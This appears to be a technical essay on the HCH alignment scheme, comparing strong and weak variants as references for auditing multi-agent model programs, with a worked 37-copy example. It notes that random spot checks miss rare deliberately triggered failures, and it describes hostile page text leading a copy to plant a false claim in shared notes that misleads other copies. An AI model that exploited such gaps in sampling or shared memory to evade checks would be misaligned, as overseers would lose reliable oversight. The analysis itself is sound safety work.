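Strong HCH is a poor test of resemblance because it can run any program that halts, one step per copy. For example, a program might put events in date order but leave out any that would embarrass its owner. A chain of copies in strong HCH can run this program, and the finished list will leave out the embarrassing events even though every copy does its job honestly. The same construction works for any program that halts, so we learn almost nothing about a system from knowing that strong HCH could produce its behaviour. Weak HCH has the same problem with any program that finishes in exponential time, which covers nearly everything people run.

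A more informative comparison matches each call the system made to one node, rather than checking whether some tree could produce the same output. It also limits what a call may read and how much work it may do. Without these limits, the dishonest program could pass as a tree with a single node that reads the whole file and works for any length of time. Ought wants the visible part of each workspace to have a fixed, finite size, so that H's way of responding is finite too. If a call may read only one page or two short answers, any call that reads all 1,024 pages fails, even if its list is correct.

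The limits allow the chain of copies that each apply one rule, since each copy reads and does very little, but the chain lacks H's judgement. Testers can check for that judgement with the condition from imitative amplification, M(q) = H(q, M). They pick a call at random, give a person the same question and the same help, and compare the two replies. A person who received only "State: A. Head: 1" and a rule to apply could not tell what the work was for, and might refuse to continue.

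Random sampling can miss rare failures. If 5 per cent of a system's calls were bad, 100 random checks would miss all of them less than 1 per cent of the time. If only one call in 10,000 were bad, the same checks would find nothing 99 per cent of the time. Sampling therefore gives little protection against a rare failure that an attacker triggers on purpose.

### Stored answers and weak HCH

Measuring against weak HCH can create the opposite problem and make a program look unfaithful when it only saves work. If a program caches its replies, an investigator reading the logs would see text from one branch arrive in another, which weak HCH forbids. But if H is deterministic, the cache doesn't change any answer.

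The proof starts at the bottom of the tree. A copy that asks no sub-questions sees only the question it received, so two such copies with the same question send the same reply. Two copies one level up that receive the same question ask the same first sub-question, get the same answer, so ask the same second sub-question, and so on until they send the same reply. The argument repeats at every level, as long as every chain of questions ends. The stored reply is therefore word for word what a fresh copy would have sent.

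"The same input" has to include everything a copy can see. If copies can see their remaining budget, or a file that someone edits between two calls, a stored reply may differ from a fresh one.

Randomness also breaks the proof. Suppose a copy answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a node asks three fresh copies and takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the node is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. With a cache, all three replies are the same, so the node is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Numbering the attempts in the text of the question solves this, because the cache then treats them as three different inputs.

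Caching saves even more work when messages contain pointers. Ought explains that if H chose an action without opening a pointer, the system can reuse that action whatever the pointer leads to. For example, H's first step in counting the items in a list may be to open the list, whether it contains five events or 1,024. The reuse is exact if H is deterministic, since H can't react to something H hasn't seen. Reusing an answer because two questions seem to mean the same thing is riskier. "Which events happened before 1871?" and "Which events happened by 1871?" may have different answers, so a system that reuses one answer for the other question could make an error that no copy of H made.

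To find out whether storage only saves work, testers can switch it off and rerun the program with the same random choices. If the replies stay the same, weak HCH is still a fair reference for the program's answers. If they change, the storage probably holds something that fresh copies can't recreate, such as a draft or a subagent's memory, and the program needs strong HCH as its reference.

The choice of variant depends on whether the comparison is about answers or structure. The program's stored list of all 1,024 events in order is too long for any node in weak HCH to send. But if no copy makes a mistake, someone who asks for event 418 gets the same reply from the list as from a fresh search through the pages. The program therefore matches weak HCH in its answers but strong HCH with pointers to text in its structure.

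### Three readings of HCH

Some disagreements about the right variant come from disagreements about what HCH is. Adam Shimi's *Epistemology of HCH* describes three readings of HCH and the questions that go with each.

HCH can be read as a philosophical abstraction, an attempt to make loose intuitions about enlightened judgement precise. Two such intuitions are that an enlightened judgement should take in many perspectives and that it shouldn't change without new information. Shimi borrows from Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda the standard of preferring simple ideas that fit our intuitions in the cases where we trust them. Collman's argument belongs to this reading because it tests HCH against the intuition that an enlightened answer should answer the question. People who read HCH this way will choose a variant for what it does to H's judgement. They might prefer strong HCH because a copy that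 remembers its work is more like a person thinking for a long time, or weak HCH because a copy that has thought for a thousand years may no longer share H's values.

Shimi also describes HCH as an intermediate alignment scheme, more concrete than a philosophical ideal but less concrete than a training method. People who read HCH this way assume it is what we want, and mainly ask how closely builders can approximate it and what resources that takes. In one of Ought's experiments, people judged claims about film reviews while seeing only one step of the argument. The results are evidence about what a small, real version of HCH can do, but not about whether HCH is aligned, which is an assumption of the experiment. This reading gives a practical reason to favour weak HCH, since plain text is easier to collect from people and no experimenter can save a person's state of mind.

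The remaining reading treats HCH as a model of computation, with H replaced by a Turing machine or by an oracle, a black box that answers questions. Abram Demski, for example, describes HCH as a "bounded reflective oracle", a kind of machine that can answer questions about what it would itself do. He compares it with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Logical induction has rationality guarantees, and Demski sees no reason to expect HCH to satisfy them by default. He wonders whether an assumption about H could supply them, such as that people eventually notice and correct beliefs that would lead them to accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Strong HCH is attractive for this kind of work because it can compute the most, and it doesn't matter here that H may only be applying rules to symbols.

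One person can therefore say that strong HCH covers a coding agent, meaning that copies of H could carry out its program, while another says that the agent is nothing like HCH, meaning that no person's considered judgement guides it, and both can be right. Shimi cautions that most research draws on more than one reading, so a writer may switch between these meanings within a single argument.

### One program under every rule

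For example, a program might have to find the ten events in the file that mattered most to a town's growth. The top copy of the model gives 256 pages to each of four subagents, and each of these gives 32 pages to each of eight more. This makes two levels of calls and 37 copies in all. Each copy replies in text with its ten best candidates, and its caller can resume it later. All 37 copies can read and write one shared file of notes.

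Suppose the developer claims that the program is safe because every copy starts fresh and affects the others only through questions and answers.

| Rule | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest variant with every channel | None | Strong HCH has persistence and pointers, but its copies can't overwrite one another's notes |
| Variant whose safety argument the developer claims | Weak HCH | Fails, because of the resumed copies and the shared notes |
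| Strong HCH by default | Strong HCH | Fails when paired call by call, but passes if only the final output counts |
| Permitted output | Weak HCH | Passes, because the replies are plain text and the rule ignores the notes |

The last result is misleading. A model trained on the program's replies would learn answers that depended on the notes, although its output format would suggest weak HCH.

The notes also defeat the developer's safety claim in practice. If page 600 contains hostile text, the copy that reads it might write "Pages 1 to 256 are forgeries" in the notes. Copies in other branches may then ignore those pages, even if the false claim never appears in any question or reply. Zhu's version of strong HCH has writable memory, so it would allow both the program and this attack.

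Whichever variant the developer chooses, the fair comparison is with a tree that has two levels of consultation below the top. Against a deeper tree, the program would fail because it is shallow, and the developer would learn nothing about its channels.

To fit strong HCH, the program has to stop overwriting data. Each change to the notes would create a new version, and the copy that made the change would return a pointer to that version with its reply. The copy above would then combine the versions it received. Each state of a resumed copy would also need its own name. The four main subagents could no longer see one another's notes while working in parallel. If they need those notes, the top copy can run them one after another and hand each the latest version, which would take up to four times as long. Ought's one-use pointers would have a similar effect, since only one copy at a time could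 use the notes.

Resumed copies also need a limit. If a copy can read 32 pages per reply and its caller can resume it indefinitely, one copy could read all 1,024 pages in 32 replies. The tree would then amount to a single agent with a long memory. A lifetime cap of eight replies would hold each copy to 256 pages, the share a main subagent already has.

To fit weak HCH, as the developer claims it does, the program has to drop its writable notes and stop resuming copies. It can keep the read-only event file, and it can keep a cache if repeated questions would get the same answers without it. A follow-up question would go to a fresh copy and include the earlier reply.

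This task can still be done under these changes. If the copies rank events consistently, any event in the overall top ten is also in the top ten for the 32 pages and the 256 pages it comes from. A main subagent therefore has to compare only 80 candidates, and the top copy only 40. But the program loses context. For example, a copy that reads about a new bridge may not know that the bridge mattered because of a flood described in another branch's pages. The top copy can recover some of this context by sending its 40 candidates and the original pages to fresh copies and asking what they would change.

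The changes would add much more work if the task were to rank all 1,024 events by importance, because the full ranking would not fit in a reply and weak HCH would have to rebuild it a few places at a time. For that task, the developer would do better to keep pointers, add the caps, and drop the claim that copies affect one another only through text.
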